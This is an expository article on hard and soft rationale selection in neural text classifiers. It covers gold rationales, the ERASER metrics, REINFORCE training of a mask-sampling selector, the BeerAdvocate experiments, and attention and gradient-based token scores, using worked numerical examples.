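# Hard and soft rationale selection in neural text classifiers

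## What a rationale is and the two ways of selecting one

Text classification assigns a text to one or more categories from a fixed list, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Neural classifiers take the text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and return a probability for each category, but no explanation. A rationale is the part of the text that a person or program offers to explain the classification.

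A program can pick the rationale in two main ways. Hard selection keeps or removes each token before the classifier reads the text. Soft selection leaves the whole text in place, gives every token a weight, and may later turn the weights into a highlight. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the best-known hard method, which was designed to learn without anyone marking the important words by hand. The common advice to prefer soft selection when there are no such marks is therefore not obviously right, and testing it requires more precise terms than the literature usually supplies.

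Take a film review of one sentence:

> A slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending works.

The review has 14 tokens, counting the comma and the full stop. Suppose a classifier gives it a 0.92 probability of being positive. One rationale for that decision is "the acting is superb". This is an extractive rationale because its words come from the review. *From outputs to insights*, a survey of the field (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024), contrasts extractive rationales with abstractive ones, which are free-text explanations that need not reuse the review's words. Hard and soft selection produce only extractive rationales.

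### Gold rationales

A gold rationale is one that a human annotator has marked. The practice goes back to *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007). They worked with 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database and asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it. They aimed to improve training rather than to explain the classifier's decisions. They deleted a highlighted phrase from a review and required the classifier to be less sure of the review's class when given the remaining text. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

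Gold rationales are often incomplete. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything, and four people who annotated samples of the reviews averaged from 5 to 11 highlighted phrases per review. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found very little later work that explicitly asks for exhaustive marking. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark whose measures much later work follows, collected exhaustive rationales for 50 film reviews. These covered 19.1% of the text, compared with 7.45% in 150 reviews with the ordinary annotations. An annotator of the example review might well highlight "the acting is superb" and pass over "the ending works". A program that selected "the ending works" would then count as wrong, although it had found real evidence for the class.

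### Mask, selector and predictor

Both kinds of selection come down to a mask, a list of numbers with one entry per token that fixes how much of each token passes through. In a hard mask every entry is 0 or 1. In a soft mask the entries are continuous weights, which often sum to one. Illustrative masks for the example look like this:

| Token | Gold rationale | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
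| A | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| slow | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| start | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| but | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| acting | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| is | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| superb | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| ending | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| works | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The selector is the network that produces the mask, and the predictor is the network that assigns the class. In the method of Lei and colleagues, the selector reads the whole review, gives each word a probability of selection and samples a hard mask from those probabilities. The predictor then receives only the selected words, here "acting is superb". The two networks train together, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still builds on the same pair. With a soft mask, the predictor receives all 14 tokens, some of them with low weights.

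*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the advantage of hard selection "certification of exclusion", meaning that a token outside the rationale cannot contribute to the prediction. This applies only to the predictor, since the selector has still read the excluded token. Soft selection offers no such guarantee, because a token with a weight of 0.01 can still sway the result.

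Names for the two networks vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, while DeYoung and colleagues call the selector an encoder and the predictor a decoder. "Encoder" therefore refers to different networks in two of the field's standard references. Other papers use "extractor" and "classifier". "Soft rationale" also has a second meaning. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it is an average of the highlights of several human annotators, which is unrelated to how a model selects.

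### Three places where a choice can be soft or hard

A method can be soft or hard in each of three places: the scores it computes for the tokens, the text given to the predictor, and the highlight shown to a person. It can be soft in one and hard in another, so calling the whole method soft or hard leaves out some of what it does.

The clearest case is FRESH, which Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) built from three separate models in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. A support model learns to classify the full text and is then used only to score each token's importance. An extractor converts these scores into keep-or-drop decisions (binarisation), for instance by keeping the top-scoring tokens or the best unbroken span. A new classifier then trains on the extracted snippets alone. The scores are soft, but the predictor reads hard-selected text, which is exactly what the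 user sees.

The reverse mixture is just as easy to build. A program can run an ordinary soft classifier over the whole review, then display the three heaviest tokens from the table above, "slow", "acting" and "superb", in bold. The result looks like a hard rationale, but the predictor also read the other eleven tokens. Mendez Guzman and colleagues describe a similar system, YOFO, whose rationales support a prediction but are not its input. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes a model, A2R, that uses one set of weights in both ways during training. One predictor receives them as soft attention, and another receives them as the probabilities of a hard selection. Only the hard predictor is used after training.

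| Method | Scores | Text the predictor reads | Highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | soft | hard | hard |
| FRESH | soft | hard | hard |
| A2R, after training | soft | hard | hard |
| Attention shown as a heat map | soft | soft | soft |
| Attention cut to the top tokens | soft | soft | hard |

Every row begins with soft scores, so hard and soft selection, as the terms are used here, differ on the middle question, whether the predictor reads the whole text or only the chosen part. The advice to "prefer soft selection" is therefore ambiguous. Someone who takes it to mean soft scores can follow it and still end up with FRESH, whose predictor reads only the chosen part, just as the predictor of Lei and colleagues does.

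### Two meanings of "no gold rationales"

The condition attached to the advice, "no gold rationales", is also unclear. It may mean that there are none for training, or that there are none for either training or testing.

Lei and colleagues trained their selector without human rationales. It learned from beer reviews and their star ratings, and they used the training objective rather than annotations to decide when to stop training. They evaluated the selector on 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect it described, such as appearance or smell. Mendez Guzman and colleagues use "unsupervised" to mean only that a method is trained without human rationales.

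Datasets often have no human rationales at all. Two of the five that Jain and colleagues used, one of single sentences from film reviews and one of news articles, lacked even a figure for how long a human rationale would be. Class labels are enough to train a hard or a soft method on such datasets, but there are no human rationales to compare against if the selector tends to pick uninformative tokens such as commas.

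### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that the two should be kept separate. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a wrong account of the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no account. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

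Agreement with gold rationales is therefore evidence of plausibility. If the classifier reached 0.92 mainly because of the word "works", the rationale "the acting is superb" would match the annotator's perfectly but misrepresent how the classifier reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that requiring perfect faithfulness will only produce counterexamples.

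### The measures

DeYoung and colleagues set out the measures that most comparisons use, and three of these measures require gold rationales. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of selected tokens that are gold, and recall, the share of gold tokens that the method selected. The hard mask in the table picks three of the four gold tokens and no others, so precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and token F1 is 0.86.

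Intersection-over-union F1 (IOU F1) compares spans. It divides the number of tokens that two spans share by the number they cover together, and counts a match when the result exceeds 0.5. If the selector picks "acting is superb" and the gold rationale is "the acting is superb", the spans share three of four tokens, which gives 0.75 and a match. IOU F1 penalizes scattered selections much more than token F1 does. If the selector picks only "acting" and "superb", token F1 is 0.67, but IOU F1 is zero because each word is a separate span that covers only a quarter of the gold phrase.

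The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a metric for soft scores. It is computed by lowering a threshold through the scores and measuring precision and recall at each step, so a method scores higher when it ranks gold tokens above the rest, and no fixed cut-off is needed. In the example, the gold tokens rank 1st, 3rd, 7th and 8th by weight, which gives an area of about 0.65 when summed in steps. A random order would give something near 0.29, the share of gold tokens in the review.

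The remaining two measures are tests of faithfulness and need no gold rationales in principle. They turn conditions that Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had placed on a good rationale into scores. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text $x$, and $r$ the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

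Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 on the full review, 0.55 with the rationale removed, and 0.88 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37, and higher is better because removing the right words should lower the probability. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and lower is better because the right words should be nearly enough by themselves.

Both formulas require a hard rationale. To apply them to soft scores, DeYoung and colleagues keep the top $k$ tokens, with $k$ equal to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. The measures then depend on human rationales, but only to set $k$. Their alternative avoids this dependence by averaging the results over cuts at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Muscato and colleagues also use soft versions of both measures, which perturb each token according to its weight instead of binarising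 the scores.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the drop from one, so that higher sufficiency is better and the example scores 0.96 instead of 0.04. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the full-text probability, which turns 0.37 into 0.40.

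It is harder to say what counts as a good score. Carton and colleagues found that a model that classified comments as personal attacks or not answered "no attack" even when it received no text, so an empty rationale looks perfectly sufficient for that class. They therefore rescale scores by the gap between the model's outputs for the full text and for an empty input. If the example classifier gave 0.50 to an empty review, the gap would be 0.42, and the comprehensiveness of 0.37 would be 88% of the largest drop one could expect. They also found that human rationales often scored poorly. In five of six datasets, these were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model tested, than for much simpler classifiers (logistic regression or random forests). *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that sufficiency is useful for ranking methods, but that a high or low value means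 little by itself.

### What ERASER contains

DeYoung and colleagues collected seven existing datasets, each with class labels and gold rationales, and put them in one format. Agreement in the table is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators agree completely.

| Dataset | Decision | Instances | Average tokens | Gold share of text (training) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
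| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not change an outcome? | 9,889 | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | Yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia passage | 10,661 | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 110,190 | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer true? | 32,091 | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
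| CoS-E | Which of five answers fits a commonsense question? | 10,917 | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | 568,939 | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Of the seven datasets, only Movie Reviews, which reuses the collection that Zaidan and colleagues annotated, involves classifying a single text, as in the example. The other six pair a text with a question, a claim or a second sentence. All seven include gold rationales for training, so an experimenter who wants to study training without them has to withhold them from the model.

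The benchmark also scores the two kinds of selection differently, using token F1 and IOU F1 for hard methods and AUPRC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency for soft methods. DeYoung and colleagues do not test the hard methods for faithfulness, reasoning that the predictor saw only the rationale. Task accuracy is therefore the only measure in their results that directly compares hard and soft methods.

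## Hard selection by sampling a binary mask

DeYoung and colleagues said they did not test the faithfulness of hard methods because the predictor saw only the rationale, which is also the main argument for using these methods. The strongest case for them is the design of Lei and colleagues, who had in mind fields such as medicine, where someone must be able to check the basis of a decision. They expected that most practical applications would have to work without annotated rationales. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still presents the design as a way to avoid the difficulty of explaining a classifier after the fact when it was not built to be explainable.

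Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

### From probabilities to a rationale

The selector runs two recurrent networks over the full text, one from left to right and the other from right to left. Each network processes the words in order and keeps a summary of those it has processed. At each token $t$, the selector combines the two summaries into one number, the logit $s_t$, which the logistic function converts into a probability of selection, $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-s_t})$. The summaries let the probability depend on context, so "works" can get a high probability in "the ending works" and a low one in "he works in a bank".

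The model then samples $z_t$ for each token from a Bernoulli distribution, so $z_t = 1$ with probability $p_t$ and $z_t = 0$ otherwise. These samples form the hard mask $z$, and the predictor receives only the tokens with $z_t = 1$.

In the simpler version of the selector the draws are independent once the text is given, so the probability of a whole mask is a product:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(z_t \mid x).$$

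Suppose that in the example review the selector gives "acting" a probability of 0.8, "is" 0.6, "superb" 0.9, and each of the other eleven tokens 0.1. The chance of drawing exactly "acting is superb" is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9¹¹, or about 14%. The predictor will therefore receive many other selections during training, including "acting superb", which has about a 9% chance.

Independent selection cannot coordinate its choices. In this example it drops "is" 40% of the time, whether or not it has just kept "acting". Lei and colleagues note that it can neither choose a phrase as a unit nor avoid choosing a word that it has already chosen elsewhere. Their second version makes each draw depend on the earlier ones:

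$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}).$$

An additional small recurrent network tracks the choices so far. The selector could then keep "is" with probability 0.95 after keeping "acting" and 0.05 after dropping it. Lei and colleagues call this dependent or recurrent selection.

### The cost of a mask

Each sampled mask receives a cost with three parts. For a single rating $y$ and the predictor's estimate $\hat{y}(z,x)$, it is

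$$c(z) = \big(\hat{y}(z,x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The squared error is large when the selected words are not enough to make the prediction. The second term adds $\lambda_1$ for every selected token, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ for every switch between selected and unselected text. With class labels, cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) usually replaces the squared error.

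Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that without the length penalty, nothing would stop the selector from keeping the whole text, which would turn the system back into an ordinary classifier.

In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$. The rationale "acting is superb" has three tokens and two switches, so its penalty is $7\lambda_1$. Dropping "is" removes one token but adds two switches, which raises the penalty to $10\lambda_1$. Keeping "is" therefore gives the selector a lower loss, unless the word harms the prediction.

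They tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004, which are large enough for the penalties to compete with accuracy. The average beer review in their data has 145 words. At $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, selecting 13% of them, about 19 words, adds 0.0057 to the loss for length alone, while their best full-text network had a mean squared error of 0.0087. Later versions control length more directly. Jain and colleagues penalize only words beyond a set share of the text, and *Learn from A Rationalist* penalizes the squared distance from a target number.

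### Why the exact expected cost is out of reach

Since the mask is random, training minimizes the average cost over all masks, each weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(z)] = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}^n} p(z \mid x)\, c(z).$$

The sum has $2^n$ terms, one for each possible mask. The 14-token example review has 16,384 masks, a 20-token text has 1,048,576, and a beer review of average length has about 4 × 10⁴³. Each term requires a separate run of the predictor, because the effect of keeping "superb" may depend on whether "not" is also kept.

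The penalties are easier to average than the prediction error, which is the only part that requires the full sum over masks. With independent draws, the expected number of selected tokens is the sum of the probabilities, 3.4 in the earlier example. Lei and colleagues still estimated the prediction error and both penalties from sampled masks.

Averaging the loss over masks also differs from averaging the predictions. Suppose a selector picks each of two masks half the time, and the predictor gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 with one mask and 0.1 with the other. The average probability is 0.5, which gives a loss (its negative logarithm) of 0.69, while the average of the two separate losses is 1.20. Bastings and colleagues show that the average loss over masks is always at least as large as the loss of the averaged prediction. Training on the average loss therefore discourages the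 selector from mixing good masks with bad ones, which is useful because a user will see only one rationale.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This calculation fails at the Bernoulli draw because a small change in the selector's probabilities doesn't produce a small change in the mask. If the probability for "works" rises from 0.50 to 0.51, its sampled mask value usually stays the same and occasionally jumps from 0 to 1.

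REINFORCE gets round this by differentiating the probabilities of the masks instead of the masks themselves. Let $\theta$ stand for the selector's parameters. They affect the cost only through the choice of mask, so the gradient of the expected cost is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[c(z)] = \sum_z c(z)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

This still has $2^n$ terms, and it is not yet an average that sampling could estimate. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, and substituting this yields

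$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[c(z)] = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, c(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its mask, so the program can estimate the sum by drawing a few masks from the selector, multiplying each mask's cost by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The predictor is simpler to train because its parameters affect the cost directly. The program backpropagates through the predictor for each sampled mask and averages the gradients.

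With independent selection, the derivative of $\log p(z \mid x)$ with respect to the logit $s_t$ is $z_t - p_t$, so one sampled mask gives the gradient estimate $c(z)(z_t - p_t)$ for that logit. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which gave REINFORCE its name, derived the same expression for a randomly firing unit, with a reward to maximize instead of a cost. The paper also proved that the average update follows the true gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, traces the underlying idea to several groups in the 1960s.

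The selector's gradient estimate uses only the final value of the loss, not how the predictor computed it, so the predictor can take many forms. Lei and colleagues suggest, for example, a convolutional network or a boosting classifier, which combines many simple classifiers. The drawback is that the selector gets only one number as feedback on its choices for all the tokens.

### One token

Suppose a selector is uncertain about one token in a text and keeps it with probability $p = 0.5$. The loss is 0.2 if the selector keeps the token and 0.8 if it drops it. The expected loss is $0.2p + 0.8(1-p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$, and its gradient with respect to the logit of $p$ is $-0.6\,p(1-p) = -0.15$. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent raises the logit and makes the selector more likely to keep the token, which is the choice with the lower loss.

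The program does not know this average, however. It makes one draw and calculates $c(z)(z-p)$:

| Draw | Cost | $z - p$ | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Dropped | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.15 |

The two estimates average −0.15, as they should, but half of all updates go in the wrong direction. When the selector keeps the token, which is the better choice, the positive estimate makes it less likely to do so again. Because every loss here is positive, REINFORCE lowers the probability of whatever the selector has just drawn, and the selector learns only because the update is larger after the draw with the higher loss. Averaging the estimates from two draws would reduce the share of updates in the wrong direction to a quarter, but would require another run of the predictor.

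A remedy that needs less computation is to subtract a baseline from the loss before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.5, keeping the token gives (0.2 − 0.5) × 0.5 = −0.15 and dropping it gives (0.8 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = −0.15, so both draws give the exact gradient. Subtracting a constant does not distort the average, because $z-p$ averages zero. Williams allowed any baseline that does not depend on the draw it corrects, such as a running average of past rewards, but his analysis gave no reason to prefer one over another.

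### Many tokens with a shared cost

The baseline works perfectly here only because a single token accounts for all the variation in the cost. In a longer text, the cost also varies with which other tokens are selected, and a constant cannot cancel that variation.

To see the effect, suppose that a text has $n$ tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and that keeping any one of them lowers the cost by 0.6 regardless of the rest. Let the baseline be the average cost. The true gradient for the first token's logit is still −0.15, but the estimate from one mask is now

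$$-0.15\,(1 + S),$$

where $S$ adds 1 for every other token whose draw matched the first token's and subtracts 1 for every other token whose draw did not. With two tokens, half of the estimates are −0.30 and half are zero. With three, a quarter are +0.15, which points the wrong way again. With 14 tokens, as in the example review, 29% of the estimates point the wrong way and another 21% are zero.

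The standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the size of the true gradient. For 145 tokens it is 12 times as large, so the program would have to average 144 masks per review to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. The noise is lower in real reviews, since most words hardly affect the rating, and the draws vary less as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Early in training, though, the selector's probabilities do not yet reflect which words matter.

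Without a baseline, the noise grows even faster. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives a variance of order $D^2$ for a loss that is the sum of $D$ terms. Terms unrelated to a given parameter still add to the variance of its gradient estimate.

Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, addressed the same problem in robot control, where a program chooses many movements at once and receives one reward. They gave each choice its own baseline, which may depend on all the other choices. In the example above, the baseline for the first token would be the average of the cost with that token kept and the cost with it dropped, with the other draws unchanged. Every estimate is then −0.15 again. Computing these baselines requires the cost of masks that the selector did not draw. For a 145-word review,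 an exact calculation would take 145 extra runs of the predictor per mask, so Wu and colleagues trained another network to estimate the missing values.

Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction only as a possible addition. They trained successfully on their data without it, but others have found the procedure difficult. Jain and colleagues describe REINFORCE training as high-variance and particularly sensitive to settings such as the penalty weights, and many later methods replace it with differentiable approximations to sampling. *Learn from A Rationalist* describes another obstacle, a "chicken and egg" problem in joint training. The selector needs feedback from a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs useful selections to become competent. The pair can converge on a poor choice of words, a failure known as interlocking.

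These difficulties all arise in training, so the reader of a rationale does not have to deal with sampled gradients. The trained model keeps the property that justified hard selection, which is that the classifier receives only the selected words.

### Certification of exclusion

If two texts have the same tokens wherever $z_t = 1$, the predictor gives both the same output under the mask $z$. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this guarantee certification of exclusion. Suppose the mask keeps "acting is superb" and the predictor returns 0.88. Replacing the excluded word "slow" with "dull" while holding the mask fixed leaves the output at exactly 0.88.

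The guarantee depends on removing tokens before the predictor processes them. In modern classifiers, each word's internal representation soon absorbs information from all the others. As Jain and colleagues argue, a high score on the representation of "superb" may therefore reflect an unknown mixture of words. *Learn from A Rationalist*, which uses the language model BERT for both networks, multiplies each token's initial vector by the mask, so dropped tokens become zeros before BERT can mix them with their neighbours. Masking BERT's output vectors would not preserve the guarantee, because the vectors for the kept words would already contain information from the dropped ones.

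Hard selection requires no assumptions about how the predictor works, so the predictor can be as complex as the task demands. Jain and colleagues mention the concern that a classifier may use a sensitive feature such as gender. With a hard mask, an auditor can check the rationale for gendered words and, if there are none, conclude that the predictor read none. The selector's choice of mask may still pass information to the predictor, which limits what the audit can establish.

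The guarantee is especially useful for a dataset without gold rationales because it follows from how the system is built and does not need to be checked against human annotations. It does not ensure that the selected words are the ones a person would choose, so Lei and colleagues needed an experiment to test that.

### The beer-review experiment

The reviews came from BeerAdvocate, whose users write a review of a beer, rate its appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and give an overall rating. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky had collected about 1.6 million of these reviews for *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012). Lei and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A selector trained on the smell rating should learn by itself to pick out the words about smell.

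The raw data made that difficult because people who like how a beer smells tend to like everything else about it. The correlation between pairs of aspect ratings averaged 63.5%. A sentence praising the taste therefore helps to predict the smell rating, and choosing it is consistent with the selector's training objective.

Lei and colleagues reduced the correlations between the ratings by selecting which reviews to train on. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicted its rating from the other four, then kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. This left between 80,000 and 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50%.

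That step uses no gold rationales, but it needs more than one rating per text to find the less correlated cases, and many datasets lack these ratings. The experiment shows that a hard selector can learn without marked words when the label depends mainly on one kind of content, but not how well the same selector would do on the unfiltered reviews.

The test used sentence labels that McAuley and colleagues had gathered. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk agreed with the researchers' labels in only about 30% of cases (a kappa of 0.11). McAuley and colleagues then hired two people who could answer questions about beer, who independently labelled 1,000 reviews with a kappa of 0.93.

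The labels mark whole sentences, not the specific words that justify the rating, so precision in the experiment is the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. When the aspect is smell, even "the" counts as correct if it comes from a sentence about smell. The comparison does not use recall, so Lei and colleagues adjusted the methods to select similar amounts of text, about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects.

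| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention, cut to the heaviest words | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Hard selection, independent | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Hard selection, recurrent | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The recurrent selector's precision was higher than attention's by 15.7 points on appearance, 6.7 on smell and 14.9 on palate. Bastings and colleagues later rebuilt the model and obtained nearly the same precision. Independent selection came within 1.5 points of recurrent selection on every aspect but took longer to learn. Both versions made poor selections at first, and precision rose only after several epochs (passes through the training data) of trial and error, as one would expect from noisy gradients.

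The attention model computed a weight for each word, averaged the network's internal states using those weights, and predicted the rating from the average. Lei and colleagues then took the words with the largest weights as the rationale. As they describe it, this model had no penalty for long or discontinuous rationales, so it was never trained to predict from only a few words. The hard selector had both penalties. Its lead is therefore evidence for hard selection combined with its cost function, and the lead might be smaller over an attention model that had also learned to concentrate its weights.

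Lei and colleagues trained the recurrent version to predict all the ratings and varied the penalties. Its error came close to that of the best network that used the full text, even when it selected only a small part of each review.

In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues used AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. The data had no marked rationales, even for testing, so they judged the selected words by how well they worked as a substitute for the full question. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the true matches rank near the top. The full body of the question scored 53.0 on the test set, while the recurrent selector scored 54.6 with 11.6% of the words and 55.6 with 32.8%.

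The comparison is somewhat biased in the selector's favor because the selector could also take words from the question's title, and the title alone scored 60.0 with 10.1% of the words. But the selector also picked out useful text missing from titles, notably error messages, which help identify questions about the same fault.

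## Soft selection by weighting every token

Lei and colleagues' hard selector samples masks and learns from one noisy number for each. A soft selector can learn its token weights by ordinary backpropagation, so it does not need to sample masks.

The best-known source of such weights is attention, which Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their network takes a weighted average over all the English words for each French word it produces. They argued for soft weights using the example of "the man", which translates to "l'homme". A hard alignment would pair "the" with "l'", but the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the next word, so the network needs both. Classifiers have the same problem with a phrase like "hardly superb". If a hard mask drops "hardly", the predictor receives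 the opposite of what the reviewer wrote, whereas a classifier with soft weights still has both words.

Bahdanau and colleagues interpret each weight as the probability of picking that word, which makes the weighted average an expected value. This average has one term per word, so a program can compute it exactly, unlike the expected loss over hard masks.

### Additive attention

A recurrent network or a model such as BERT first turns each token $t$ into a vector $h_t$, its contextual state, which also carries information about the surrounding words. In the version that Mendez Guzman and colleagues give for text classification, the model then computes

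$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

The classifier learns $W$, $b$ and $v$ during training. The logit $e_t$ is a raw score for the token, and the softmax turns the logits into weights that sum to one. A final layer then predicts the class from the weighted average $h_\alpha$. "Additive" refers to the original formula, which adds a transformed query, such as the state of the translation so far, inside the tanh. A classifier of single texts has no query, so only the constant $b$ is added. Jain and Wallace (2019) study classifiers of this design in *Attention is not Explanation* and doubt that the weights explain the predictions.

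Take a six-token text with logits 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 2:

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| acting | 1 | 2.72 | 0.08 |
| is | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| superb | 3 | 20.09 | 0.61 |
| and | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| moving | 2 | 7.39 | 0.22 |

The exponentials add up to 33.19, and each token's weight is its exponential divided by that total. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the weights unchanged, so the weights rank the tokens within one text and do not measure how much evidence the text contains. The weights sum to one even when the text contains no evidence.

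The gradient is just as easy to write down. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $h_\alpha$. With the states held fixed,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \alpha_t\, g^\top (h_t - h_\alpha).$$

Suppose each state is a single number, a score for "positive": 2 for "superb", 1.5 for "moving", 0.5 for "acting" and 0 for the rest. The weighted score is 1.59, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.83. If the review is positive, the gradient is −0.043 for the logit of "superb", +0.003 for "moving", +0.015 for "acting" and +0.008 for each of the others. Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of "superb" and lowers all the others. One run of the model gives an exact gradient for every token, which REINFORCE cannot do.

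Training on the class label can concentrate the weight on the strongest word and leave other real evidence with very little. In the example, "moving" is evidence for the right class, but it loses a little weight because its vote is below the average of 1.59.

### Attention inside BERT

Transformer models such as BERT have several sets of attention weights, known as heads, in each layer, so researchers have to choose which weights to use as scores. Jain and colleagues use the second-to-last layer. They take the weights from a special marker at the start of the text, whose final state feeds the classifier, and average them over the heads. Muscato and colleagues compare the marker's weights with an average of the weights from every token. Writing in 2026, they still regard attention as a practical and widely used substitute for a model's own explanation.

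The result also depends on how a method scores rare words, which BERT breaks into pieces. Jain and colleagues add up the weights of the pieces, while *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), which studies the classification of cancer reports, averages them. A word in three pieces with weights of 0.1 each scores 0.3 by adding and 0.1 by averaging, which could move a long medical term in or out of the highlight.

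*Learning to Explain* (2026) avoids these choices by training a small network to convert BERT's attention patterns into token scores. However, the network learns from human rationales, so it doesn't help when none are available.

### Scores from gradients

A second kind of score measures how sensitive the classifier is to each word. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) approximates the class score by a linear function of the word vectors and takes its slope. For a word with vector $x_t$ and a class score $S_y$, backpropagation gives the gradient $g_t = \partial S_y / \partial x_t$, which has one entry for each entry of $x_t$. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives two ways to reduce it to one number:

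$$\text{norm: } \lVert g_t \rVert, \qquad \text{gradient times input: } |x_t^\top g_t|.$$

The two formulas can rank words differently. Suppose that "superb" has the vector (0.5, −1) and the gradient (0.6, 0.8), while "the" has the vector (0.1, 0.1) and the gradient (1.2, 0.5). "The" scores higher by the norm (1.3 against 1.0), but "superb" scores higher by gradient times input (0.50 against 0.17). Both formulas also discard the sign, so a word that counts strongly against the class can score as high as one that supports it.

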